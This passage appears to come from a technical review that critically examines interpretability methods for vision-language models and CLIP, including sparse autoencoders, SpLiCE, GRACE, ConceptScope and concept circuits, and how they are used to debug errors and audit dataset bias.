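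A hypothetical image with three patches shows the difference. A table fills two patches and a gloved hand fills the third. When the model processes the word "hand", it attends mostly to the third patch.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Plain average | Weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Table" latent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.8 |
| "Glove" latent | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Attention | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | | |

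The plain average ranks "table" first because the table covers more of the picture. With attention weighting, "glove" scores 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 and "table" scores only 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8.

A high score makes "glove" a good candidate, but the language model may have used something else in the third patch, such as its colour. The weighting can also hide a cause. If a chair at the edge of the picture affected the answer through a single attention head, averaging over all heads could push "chair" far down the list.

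VisualScratchpad then discards the 2% of latents with the highest average activation and the 2% that are active most often, because these tend to be generic or mixed. It keeps the 20 highest-scoring latents for each word and clusters those whose scores rise and fall together across words. The user can set a whole cluster to zero, have the SAE reconstruct the patch vectors without it, and see what the model answers.

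Lim and colleagues tested ablation on an underwater photograph. The model's caption covered four topics, and the tool found four matching clusters. Removing a cluster deleted its topic from the caption and left the rest unchanged. This is only one picture, but the test is good because it checks both that the ablation has the expected effect and that it has no other effects.

### Three LLaVA-Next cases

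Lim and colleagues showed LLaVA-Next-8B a photograph of a cup on a mittened hand and asked whether the cup was on a surface or on a hand. The model answered that it was on a surface, even though it had attended to the hand and latents for gloves, including knitted ones, were active there. When the researchers changed the second option to "on a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly. They suggest that the visual concept "glove" was poorly aligned with the word "hand", so the language model did not use it.

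The picture warrants "glove", so there is no erroneous activation here. The explanation is plausible, but a reworded question is weaker evidence than an ablation. The new wording introduced the possibility of a mitten and made one option longer and more specific, and either change could have changed the answer without the glove latents. A better test would remove those latents and ask the reworded question again. If the model went back to "surface", it must have been using them. Amplifying them under the original wording would be another useful check.

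In the walking frame case, removing the wheelchair and sitting concepts corrected the answer, so this is the only one of the three cases that meets both conditions for an erroneous activation. The correction took two rounds of ablation because sitting-related latents remained after the first. Lim and colleagues note that keeping more than 20 latents per word could reduce the number of rounds.

The ablation shows that the removed latents affected the answer, but not that every one of them did, or that "wheelchair" mattered more than "sitting". "Sitting" alone could have produced the wrong answer, in which case the encoder's main mistake was about the person's posture, not the frame. Removing each concept separately would help distinguish these explanations.

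Lim and colleagues' third case uses an optical illusion that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although rabbit latents were also active. After the researchers removed the duck latents and amplified the rabbit latents, the model described a rabbit. They conclude that a model may represent concepts it doesn't mention.

The active rabbit latents are better evidence for that conclusion than the changed answer is, because amplifying a latent can make a model name something that isn't in the picture. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA a blank white image and got it to answer "lake" by setting one latent to a high value. Removing only the duck latents would have been more informative, because if the model had then described a rabbit, it would have relied on what it already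 represented.

These cases show three ways a VLM can fail, but they give no success rate. The researchers chose two from MMVP and built the third, and they don't say how many other errors they tried to correct. They also point out that the tool doesn't trace how the language model transforms the patch vectors or scale directly to large automated experiments.

### How an ablation can mislead

Ablating a concept can leave the answer unchanged even if the concept caused it. SAEs often have several latents for closely related concepts, and Lim and colleagues warn that a concept can reappear through one of these after the user has removed another. Suppose a model answers "sitting" whenever its evidence for sitting exceeds 0.5, and a "wheelchair" latent contributes 0.7 and an "armchair" latent 0.6. Removing either one leaves enough evidence for the same wrong answer, while removing both changes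 it. Someone who tested the latents one at a time would therefore dismiss both.

If a latent serves several concepts, removing it can also make one of them look responsible for a wrong answer when it isn't. For example, removing a latent that responds to both wheelchairs and walking frames might change the answer only because the model no longer clearly represents what the person is holding.

Questions with two options make this worse, since any large enough disturbance may switch the answer from one to the other. Someone who keeps removing latents until "sitting" becomes "standing" will often succeed eventually, whatever the cause. Three controls would make the result more convincing:

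- Removing the same number of randomly chosen latents with similar activations should leave the wrong answer in place.
- The model should still answer other questions about the photograph correctly, such as whether the person is old or young.
- On a picture of someone who really is in a wheelchair, the same ablation should make the model less likely to answer "sitting".

The SAE itself can change the answer too. If the debugger replaces the activation z with a reconstruction that leaves out latent j, the model loses both that latent and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. One remedy is to check that the full reconstruction still produces "sitting". Another is to subtract only the latent's own contribution from the original activation:

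z′ = z − hⱼdⱼ,

where hⱼ is the latent's activation and dⱼ its vector. This keeps the unexplained part of z, although that part may also contain traces of the concept.

### Removing words from a CLIP decomposition

SpLiCE allows a simpler intervention, because each concept is a word with a weight. Bhalla and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They set the weights of "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero and measured how well classifiers could still tell whether someone wore glasses. They also measured how accurately classifiers identified gender, which should have stayed the same.

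| Representation and classifier | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| SpLiCE, zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| SpLiCE without the glasses concepts, zero-shot | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| SpLiCE, trained linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SpLiCE without the glasses concepts, trained linear classifier | 0.59 | 0.85 |

In the zero-shot test, the removal lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on glasses and only one on gender, so it was fairly selective. With the trained classifier, accuracy fell more on both. It is harder to say whether any information about glasses remained. An accuracy of 0.69 would indicate that a good deal remained if half the people wore glasses, but if 69% of them had the same label, a classifier could score that by always giving the more common answer. Related words in the dictionary could preserve some of the information.

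This experiment deliberately makes a classifier worse, but Bhalla and colleagues also tried to correct one. They used the Waterbirds dataset, where landbirds usually appear against land backgrounds. A classifier that had learned this association recognised only 48% of waterbirds on land. When the researchers removed "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest" and all concepts containing "forest", the figure rose to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds fell only from 98% to 97%. The removal corrected a net 23% of the errors on waterbirds on land. However, a forest concept is accurate if the picture shows a forest. The classifier's mistake was to use the background as evidence about the bird.

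Both experiments changed SpLiCE's reconstruction, which lacks part of the original embedding even before any edit. They show that people who use SpLiCE in place of CLIP can edit what their classifier relies on. To explain an answer from CLIP itself, a researcher would have to subtract the concept from the original embedding and check whether the answer changes.

Peirone and colleagues instead removed concepts to test how much the similarity between two videos depends on a single concept. They took pairs of similar videos from ConVisBench, set one concept's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights and recalculated the similarity. It dropped noticeably with SpLiCE's weights but barely changed with GRACE's. They consider GRACE's stability an advantage because the videos still had the same location, subjects and objects, and a decomposition that misses one concept should not make them look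 unrelated. They illustrate the difference with selected pairs and give no average over the dataset.

This robustness mostly hinders someone trying to locate the cause of an error. Suppose two cooking videos are similar because both show a kitchen. SpLiCE might put half of its weight on "kitchen", while GRACE might put a tenth each on "kitchen", "cooking", "stove", "frying" and "meal". Removing "kitchen" from GRACE's list then has little effect, so someone debugging the model might wrongly conclude that the kitchen was unimportant, even though what these five words have in common explains most of the similarity.

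Removing related words as a group would solve this problem. Peirone and colleagues sorted a vocabulary into 120 clusters of related words and found that GRACE's 25 strongest concepts for an image class came from a median of 16 clusters, so some overlap but many don't. If removing a whole cluster still has no effect, GRACE's robustness is useful because it suggests that the result depends on several different concepts. In either case, the experiment measures how similar two decompositions are, and doesn't show what the underlying model would answer without the concept.

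### Latents that cannot steer the output

A latent can have a clear name and still give a debugger little control over the answer. Kulkarni and colleagues measured how common this is for an SAE with 65,536 latents on LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. They gave each latent two scores:

- *Interpretability* is how closely the latent's activations on a set of images follow CLIP's similarity scores for some word. The best-matching word becomes the latent's name.
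- *Steerability* comes from the test with the white image. The researchers set the latent to a high value on every patch, asked LLaVA to describe the picture in one word, and measured how close that word was in meaning to the latent's name.

Only 18.84% of latents were above average on both interpretability and steering. Another 19.87% were interpretable but steered poorly, 25.03% steered well but matched no word closely, and 36.26% were below average on both. In one failure, a latent named "toiletries" made LLaVA answer "strawberry".

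The 18.84% figure depends on using averages as cut-offs, so it does not measure the share of latents that work. Of the interpretable latents, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the others, so a clear name is only weak evidence that a latent can influence the output.

This makes an ablation that leaves the answer unchanged hard to interpret. If the "wheelchair" latent steers poorly, removing it may have no effect even though the model did mistake the frame for a wheelchair. The white-image test can't settle this, because it measures whether a latent is enough to produce a word by itself. A latent that fails the test may still have determined the answer for a real photograph when two answers were about equally likely.

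The SAE also lacked many concepts that users might want. The names of its latents covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28% of 20,000 common English words, partly because many of those words aren't visual. Coverage was 73% and 55% on two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the SAE's training dataset. Someone debugging a model therefore can't assume that the concept behind an error has its own latent.

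Kulkarni and colleagues address both problems with a *concept bottleneck SAE*. They add up each latent's two scores and keep only the best 30,000 latents. Then they add one new unit for each concept that the user has asked for but the remaining latents don't cover. They train each new unit to help reconstruct the activations, match CLIP's scores for its concept, and change the reconstruction in a way that the unit's own encoder can detect. The last goal is meant to make the units steerable.

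| Latents or units | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept latents | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete new SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The new SAE has much better average scores than the original, but the latents kept from the original score almost the same on their own as the whole new SAE. Most of the improvement therefore comes from deleting latents that scored badly. The new units match their names better than the kept latents do, but steer slightly worse.

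Deleting latents leaves fewer distractions for the person debugging, but it doesn't remove anything from the VLM. If one of the deleted latents represented the cause of an error, that cause is now harder to find. The new units are more useful for debugging, because someone who suspects that the concept "wheelchair" caused the error can request a unit for it. However, that unit learns its concept from the scores of a second, smaller CLIP model and may copy that model's mistakes. If the smaller model confuses walking frames with wheelchairs, the unit could be active on a walking frame even if the encoder under investigation distinguishes them well.

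### Hallucinated objects at scale

A VLM hallucinates an object when it describes something that is not in the picture. These errors are well suited to large tests because the object's name suggests which concept to look for. To study these hallucinations, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with about 65,000 latents on LLaVA-1.5's image encoder (*Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*).

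Two examples meet both conditions for an erroneous activation. In a picture of sheep, a dog latent was also active and the model reported a dog; suppressing that latent corrected the answer. In the other picture, the model called a black apple red, and a latent for red strawberries was strongly active. Either suppressing the strawberry latent or amplifying latents for apples corrected the colour.

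To find out how general this is, Lyu and colleagues used POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in a photograph. Ten latents ranked among the 20 most active for every image. They called these "always-on" and the other latents in an image's top 20 "image-specific". They then set each group to zero, and did the same to a group of random latents from outside the top 20.

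| Latents set to zero | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63% | 84.99% |
| Always-on | 84.68% | 85.08% |
| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.31% | 84.65% |
| Image-specific | 63.08% | 57.36% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific latents are the primary drivers of hallucinations, but the numbers don't support this well. Removing those latents raised the error rate by 21.6 percentage points. If F1 has its usual meaning on POPE, where "yes" is the positive answer, the two scores imply that about 18.7 points of that increase came from objects the model now missed, and only 2.9 from objects it invented.

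That is unsurprising, since the most active image-specific latents should describe what the picture contains. The random latents are also a weak control, because many may have been inactive. The experiment shows that LLaVA uses the image-specific latents. To show that unwarranted latents cause hallucinations, one would have to collect many pictures for which LLaVA reports an absent object, suppress only that object's latent, and count how often the answer becomes correct.

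In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the images. The model's answers got worse, and the set of active image-specific latents changed much more than the always-on ones. From this they developed a method for correcting the model without anyone having to identify the faulty concept. It compares a latent's activation on the clean picture, z, with its activation on a noisy copy, z_noisy, and exaggerates the difference:

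z_new = z + λ(z − z_noisy),

where λ sets the strength. The always-on latents stay as they are. Lyu and colleagues report that this consistently reduces hallucinations on several benchmarks while preserving general performance.

The method amplifies latents that noise weakens, on the assumption that they represent real content. But noise can also weaken an erroneous activation. Suppose the dog latent has an activation of 2.0 on the clean picture of sheep and 1.5 on the noisy one. With λ = 1, the method raises it to 2.5 and strengthens the mistake. The method may still help on average if most of the latents it amplifies are correct, but it does not diagnose individual errors.

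Some corrections don't use named concepts. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) attribute object hallucinations partly to the deeper layers of a VLM, where visual information gets mixed with what the model has learned from text. They isolate a direction that represents visual information and strengthen it at the depth where text suppresses it. They report about 19% fewer object hallucinations than the best competing methods. This may be more practical than searching through latents for a developer who only wants fewer errors, but it would not reveal, for example, that a dog latent had been active on a sheep.

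### Perception errors and knowledge errors

A search for erroneous visual concepts will fail if the model recognised everything correctly but lacked a fact. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate recognition errors from missing knowledge by asking the model further questions. In one example, a model placed the Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing. When asked whether the picture showed the Mukden Palace, it answered no and named the Forbidden City. Another model correctly recognised a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but gave its origin as North America.

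Vo and colleagues turned this into a series of tests:

1. They ask whether the picture shows the correct entity, and repeat the question with three wrong names. A model that doesn't get all four right has an *unknown entity* error.
2. If the model recognises the entity but answers the original question wrongly, they repeat the question with the entity's name in it.
3. If the model now answers correctly, it has an *unrecallable fact* error, because it could produce the fact once it had the name. If it is still wrong, the error is an *unknown fact*.

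Vo and colleagues applied these tests to four open-weight VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The questions were about either plants and animals or well-known people, places, logos and paintings. The researchers had removed any question that one of the models could answer without seeing the picture.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, places, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
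| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Most errors thus occurred even though the model had recognised the entity. Vo and colleagues chose questions that require factual knowledge, so the shares would differ for questions about whether someone is sitting or standing. But similar tests would be an easy first step there too. One could ask the model whether the person is using a walking frame, and then whether they are using a wheelchair. If it answers yes to the wheelchair and no to the frame, it makes sense to look for an erroneous activation in the image encoder. If it identifies the frame correctly, the language model is a more likely source of the error.

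Such answers don't prove where the error arose. Vo and colleagues stress that their categories describe how the model behaved in the tests, not why. A model may accept "pale tussock moth" and reject three other names while representing the insect too vaguely to recall where it lives. It may also recognise something when asked directly without having used it in its original answer, as Lim and colleagues suspect happened with the mitten.

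Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict the outcome from the model's internal states before it began to answer. They also blurred and degraded pictures until the model no longer recognised the entity. The scores below, averaged over the four models, measure how well the best type of probe ranked the cases, with 100 being perfect. The score for random ranking varies because some outcomes are more common than others.

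| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the entity | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether poor image quality explains a failure to recognise it | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model answers correctly after recognising it | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the entity would correct a wrong answer | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because the pictures in only one of the two groups had been degraded, so a probe could succeed by detecting blur or noise. At the other extreme, the probes could barely distinguish facts the model hadn't learned from facts it had learned but failed to retrieve. The best predictor of recognition used the model's state at the end of the image, while the best predictor of a correct answer used its state at the end of the question. This is some evidence that the two kinds of failure show up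 in different places, although a probe can predict an error from information that doesn't cause it.

Finally, Vo and colleagues used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question. OpenAI's GPT-5 applied the chosen remedy by repairing the image, identifying the entity, putting the entity's name into the question or supplying relevant facts, and the original VLM then answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. In most settings, the largest share of the gain came from questions for which GPT-5 had supplied facts. Those facts would probably have helped without any diagnosis, so the gain doesn't measure how accurate the diagnoses were. A test of the diagnoses would need to compare the chosen remedies with randomly assigned ones, or with the same remedy for every question.

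## Auditing datasets and application domains

An audit usually starts before anyone has noticed a wrong answer. The auditor has thousands of images, perhaps a classifier's training data, and wants to find patterns that could cause errors later. Decompositions help because the auditor can average them over many images. Averaging also reduces some of the mistakes that make a single decomposition unreliable, but not those that recur in every image of a class.

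### From single images to a class profile

To build a concept profile of a class, an auditor decomposes each of its images and averages the weight of every concept:

p(c, y) = average of w_c(x) over all images x in class y,

where w_c(x) is the weight of concept c in image x. Sorting the concepts by this average shows what the decomposition finds typical of the class. Bhalla and colleagues did this with SpLiCE for several ImageNet classes. Digital clocks had high weights for "lcd display" and "countdown", which distinguish them from clocks with hands. Monarch butterflies had a high weight for "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch pictures in the validation set do show purple flowers.

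The same average weight can come from very different patterns. If "swimwear" has an average weight of 0.03, it might have a weight of 0.25 in 12% of the images and zero in the rest, or a weight of 0.03 in all of them. The first pattern suggests a group of images that an auditor could find and inspect. The second could mean that the model slightly associates the whole class with swimwear, whatever the images show. Recording the share of images in which a concept is active, as well as its average weight, helps distinguish these cases. This share is easy to calculate with SpLiCE because most of its weights are exactly zero, while GRACE's weights are never zero, so it needs a cut-off for counting a concept as active.

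A high weight is also hard to interpret without a comparison. "Beach" might be common in one class because it is common in the whole dataset. Auditors can compare a class with other classes, or with the same class in another part of the data.

Waterbirds is a good test of such comparisons because its creators deliberately paired birds with backgrounds very unevenly in the training images, while the validation and test images are close to balanced. Bhalla and colleagues found that the average weight for "bamboo" in the training images was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds, a ratio of 28 to 1. In the validation and test images, it was 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds. The profile thus showed the imbalance in the training images and showed that it mostly disappeared in the other two sets.

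Bhalla and colleagues also profiled photographs of cars by model year, from 1991 to 2012. The weights for "convertible" and "yellow" generally rose and fell with the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars. They note that the weights have no meaningful unit, so a profile can show that yellow cars became more common but not what percentage were yellow.

### Bias in the data, the model or the dictionary

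An unexpected concept in a profile can have three sources:

- *Data bias*: the pictures really do show the concept unusually often.
- *Model bias*: the model's embeddings contain the concept even though the pictures don't show it.
- *Dictionary bias*: the concept gets weight because of which other words the dictionary contains or lacks.

An auditor can correct a data bias by collecting different pictures, but not a dictionary bias, which exists only in the explanation. Three checks help to tell the two apart.

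| Check | Data bias | Model bias | Dictionary bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the pictures with the highest weights | They show the concept | They don't show it | They don't show it |
| Delete the word and decompose again | The fit gets worse | The fit gets worse | The fit hardly changes |
| Add more exact words for what the pictures show | The concept stays | The concept stays | The concept loses most of its weight |

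These results are typical but not guaranteed. If the dictionary contains both "swimwear" and "bikini", deleting one may hardly affect the fit even though the pictures show swimwear. An auditor also has to expect mixed cases, since a model can exaggerate a pattern that exists in the data.

The best example of a data bias comes from the CIFAR100 class "woman", whose ten most common concepts included "bra" and "swimwear". For "man", the only clothing concepts among the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then inspected the pictures in the class "woman" and confirmed that "bra" and "swimwear" reflected their content. At least 70 of the 600 pictures, or about 12%, showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

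The count does not fully establish the difference between women and men, because Bhalla and colleagues give no matching count for the class "man". They compared the classes by their weights for "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear". A man in swimming trunks might get weight on "shirtless" or "beach" instead, which would make the difference look larger than it is. Counting pictures of undressed men would show whether the difference is real. It may well be, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the class "woman" contains many pictures of undressed women.

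"Doll" was the seventh most common concept in the class "kimono", but all the pictures showed real people, which rules out data bias for these pictures. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the concept to a bias in CLIP or its training captions. This is plausible because captions on the internet may often mention kimonos and dolls together. But the dictionary could also be responsible. "Doll" might stand in for a mixture such as "woman", "costume" and "posed", just as "poodle" stood in for the fur of a retriever. Deleting "doll" from the dictionary and recomputing the decomposition would help distinguish these explanations.

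A concept can also be accurate but easy to misread. The fifth most common concept for "face powder" was "benefit", the name of a cosmetics brand that appears in the pictures. CLIP responds strongly to writing in images, and in another image the decomposition listed words from a sign. An auditor who finds "hospital" in a profile should check whether the pictures show hospitals or only the word.

GRACE's profiles contain more possible examples of dictionary bias. Peirone and colleagues list the most active concepts for six ImageNet classes and interpret some of them as signs of bias, including a strong link between objects and places. For volcanoes, "chile" ranks second, after "volcano", and "indonesia" is also near the top. "Tokyo" ranks first for rickshaws, ahead of "bike" and two phrases about deliveries. "Ultrasound" ranks first for oscilloscopes. "Casio g", which suggests a watch, appears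 for several devices with digital displays and ranks first for cassette players.

Peirone and colleagues do not report checking the pictures behind these lists. "Chile" and "indonesia" may appear in the volcano list because of the data, since both countries have many volcanoes and many of the photographs may have been taken there. They could also come from CLIP, which may associate any volcano with places that captions often mention. One could test this by decomposing photographs of volcanoes in Iceland or Italy. If "chile" still ranks near the top, the model or the dictionary is responsible.

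The list for volcanoes starts with "volcano", but the lists for rickshaws and oscilloscopes don't start with "rickshaw" or "oscilloscope". Those words are probably missing from the dictionary, since one would expect them to come first if they were in it. If so, GRACE has to describe a rickshaw with the closest available concepts, such as a city, a bike and a delivery, and "Tokyo" would be weak evidence of where the photographs were taken. Adding "rickshaw" to the dictionary would be an easy way to test this.

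GRACE's training may add to the effect, because one of its losses rewards similar weights for images of the same class. If "tokyo" fits some rickshaw images, this loss encourages GRACE to give the word weight in the others too, which would make the profile look more uniform than the embeddings are. SpLiCE has no such loss, so running it on the same images with the same words would be a useful comparison.

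### ConceptScope: masking the concept

Looking through profiles by hand takes too long for a dataset with a thousand classes. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates the work for labelled image collections. Most of the strongest concepts in a class belong there, so the method has to separate them from concepts that only happen to appear often with the class, a task that a plain profile leaves to the reader. "Shell" should be common among sea turtles. "Beach" is also common, since about 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and only 15% are underwater, but being on a beach is not part of being a turtle.

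ConceptScope sorts the concepts of each class into three groups. Target concepts are needed to recognise the class. Context concepts occur with it but aren't needed. Bias concepts are the context concepts that are unusually strong in the class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choi and Lim train an SAE on the patch vectors of a large CLIP encoder, using ImageNet.
2. For each image and latent, they average the activation over all patches. They also turn the patch activations into a mask that marks where the concept appears.
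3. They measure *necessity* by hiding the marked region and checking how much worse the image fits the class name. They measure *sufficiency* by hiding everything else.
4. They average the two scores. A concept counts as a target if its average is well above the mean for the class, by a set number of standard deviations.
5. Among the remaining concepts, those whose average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean count as bias concepts.

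GPT-4o also writes a description of each latent, but only for people to read, so a wrong description can't change which group a concept is in.

In formulas, the two scores for concept c and class y are

N = average of P(image) / P(image without c),
S = average of P(only c) / P(image),

where P is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the class name. Suppose a picture of a sea turtle has a cosine of 0.30 with "sea turtle". With the shell hidden it has 0.20, and with only the shell visible 0.27. The shell then scores N = 1.5 and S = 0.9, with an average of 1.2. If the picture has 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 with only the beach, the beach scores 1.03 and 0.6, with an average of 0.82. The shell becomes a target concept and the beach a context concept.

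The method could fail when the model already relies heavily on the shortcut, and the risk grows with that reliance. Suppose CLIP had learned to recognise sea turtles largely by the beach. Hiding the beach might then lower the cosine to 0.22, and the beach alone might reach 0.26. The beach's average score would rise to 1.12, close to the shell's, and ConceptScope might classify the beach as a target concept, one that defines a turtle. The mistake would be easy to notice in the list of target concepts, so an auditor should read that list as well as the list of bias concepts.

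The last step compares a concept only with other concepts in the same class, so "blurred background" could count as a bias in hundreds of classes without helping a classifier tell any of them apart. The auditor could remove such cases by comparing the concept's strength across classes.

Choi and Lim tested how well ConceptScope's individual latents predicted annotated attributes in six datasets covering objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. They report that the latents did better than captions written by two VLMs. Captions from one of these, BLIP-2, gave an F1 score of 0.66 for actions but only 0.24 for emotions, perhaps because captions seldom mention facial expressions. Choi and Lim also report that ConceptScope reliably found the known background bias in Waterbirds, as well as biases in ImageNet that nobody had annotated, such as objects that often appear together.

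Recovering a known bias is stronger evidence than finding a plausible new one, but both describe the dataset as CLIP represents it. An auditor would still have to test a classifier trained on the data on turtles in other settings to learn whether it uses the beach. ConceptScope supports this by grouping test images by the concepts they contain, so the auditor can measure accuracy separately for turtles without the usual background.

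### Concept circuits: searching the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, looked for spurious correlations inside the model instead. They wanted to find concepts that a vision transformer relies on for a class although they seldom occur with it. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which turns a model's vectors into a few active concepts, as an SAE does, but learns to predict the output of each layer's MLP rather than reproduce its own input. The MLP is the part of the layer that processes each patch vector separately, and the transcoder predicts its output from the concepts active at that layer and all earlier ones.

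Because concepts in early layers help to predict the outputs of later ones, the transcoder's weights show how strongly one concept can influence another. For an earlier concept s and a later concept t, the raw weight is the inner product

w(s → t) = ⟨sum of the vectors that s writes to the layers in between, vector that t reads⟩.

This number depends only on the trained weights, so calculating it requires no images. But two unrelated concepts can have a large raw weight even if they are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the raw weight by the share of cases in which both concepts are active. A raw weight of 2.0 between concepts that are active together 5% of the time becomes 0.1, while a raw weight of 0.5 between concepts active together 60% of the time becomes 0.3. They call the resulting network of concepts the global concept circuit.

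An experiment on 50 random ImageNet classes tested whether these weights matter by setting the ten most important concepts in each class's circuit to their average activation. The table gives the accuracy for three vision transformers, which are CLIP's encoder, DINO (trained without labels or text), and one trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
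| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the combined weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined weight was a much better indicator of influential concepts than either of its parts, especially in CLIP. This is good evidence that the circuits describe something the models use. It does not show that a particular concept is spurious, since removing the wheels from the representation of a bus should also lower accuracy.

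The search for spurious concepts starts with the concept that most influences the score for a class. Chen and colleagues then check every earlier concept connected to it, using pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other collections so that the result doesn't depend on a single dataset. They sort the connected concepts by two measurements:

| | High weight in the circuit | Low weight in the circuit |
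|---|---|---|
| Often active with the class | "Causal" | "Non-discriminative" |
| Rarely active with the class | "Spurious" | Not classified |

For a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, the search found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Both match spurious features that an earlier study had found. This agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different methods. But Chen and colleagues show results for only two classes and don't say how many of the concepts flagged across all classes were false alarms. The search needs no labels for backgrounds or other attributes, but they acknowledge that a person still has to interpret each concept.

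The definition causes two problems. First, a rare concept can be a good reason for an answer. If a hummingbird's throat is visible in only a few photographs, its colour could have a high weight and low joint activity, and the search would label it spurious. Second, a misleading concept would count as "causal" if it were common. If a model relied on the beach to recognise sea turtles, and 75% of the pictures showed a beach, the beach would be grouped with the shell. Adding pictures from other collections helps only if they show turtles away from beaches.

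ConceptScope does nearly the opposite, flagging context concepts that are strong in a class. It could find the beach but would probably miss graffiti if few freight cars had any. An auditor who uses only one of the two methods will therefore overlook a category of shortcuts.

The correction for joint activity also makes the search less reliable. Chen and colleagues introduced it because raw weights between concepts that are rarely active together are often meaningless, but those are the pairs the search has to examine. Since the correction shrinks their weights, a concept needs a very large raw weight to be flagged, and that weight might itself be meaningless. An auditor should check each finding by removing the concept and testing the model on pictures that show the concept without the object, such as graffiti without a freight car. If the score for "freight car" doesn't fall, the flag was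 probably a false alarm.

### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues also used circuits to reduce a classifier's known dependence on image backgrounds. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds and traced one circuit for training images with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds. Concepts in both circuits should describe the birds, and concepts in only one should describe the background. They set each concept found in only one circuit to its average activation and measured accuracy on two groups.

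| Concepts removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Forest words, with SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Background latents, with a standard SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Background latents, with a BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Background concepts, with circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| The same number of random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The random control makes this experiment more convincing than most. Removing random active concepts pushed the classifier towards "landbird" and made the errors worse, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed. The method also beat SpLiCE, where a person had chosen the words.

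The table leaves out birds on water, which makes the result harder to judge. A classifier that predicts "waterbird" more often will do better on waterbirds against any background and worse on landbirds. The drop from 0.98 to 0.95 could reflect this, and the loss might be larger for landbirds photographed on water. The experiment also tests whether the method can remove a problem, not whether it can discover one, because the researchers knew that the background was the problem and chose the two sets of images accordingly.

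Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, removed concepts from CLIP's final embeddings without a word list or an SAE. They found the 50 directions that capture most of the variation in a set of embeddings, then rotated them together so that each image has large values on a few directions and values near zero on the rest. This rotation, called Varimax, doesn't change what the 50 directions can reconstruct, but it makes them easier to name. For example, one direction combined butterflies with furniture before the rotation, while a direction found afterwards grouped butterflies feeding on flowers.

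Any such method will return 50 directions, even for random numbers. Zhao and colleagues therefore test whether the embeddings have preferred directions at all. They randomly rotate each image's embedding separately, which destroys any direction that the images share, and compare the result with the original. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs had clear preferred directions, but embeddings of random noise did not (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on the two measures). The test is a sensible safeguard for an audit, but it applies to the embeddings as a whole and can't show that any one of the 50 concepts is real.

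Zhao and colleagues remove a spurious concept by rebuilding each image's embedding without that concept's direction, then classify the image by comparing the new embedding with the class names. They tested this on three datasets. Waterbirds has misleading backgrounds. iWildCam contains wildlife camera pictures, in which a model can recognise the camera's location instead of the animal. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task was to recognise blond hair without relying on glasses.

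| Measure | CLIP | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | Spurious concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.2% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |

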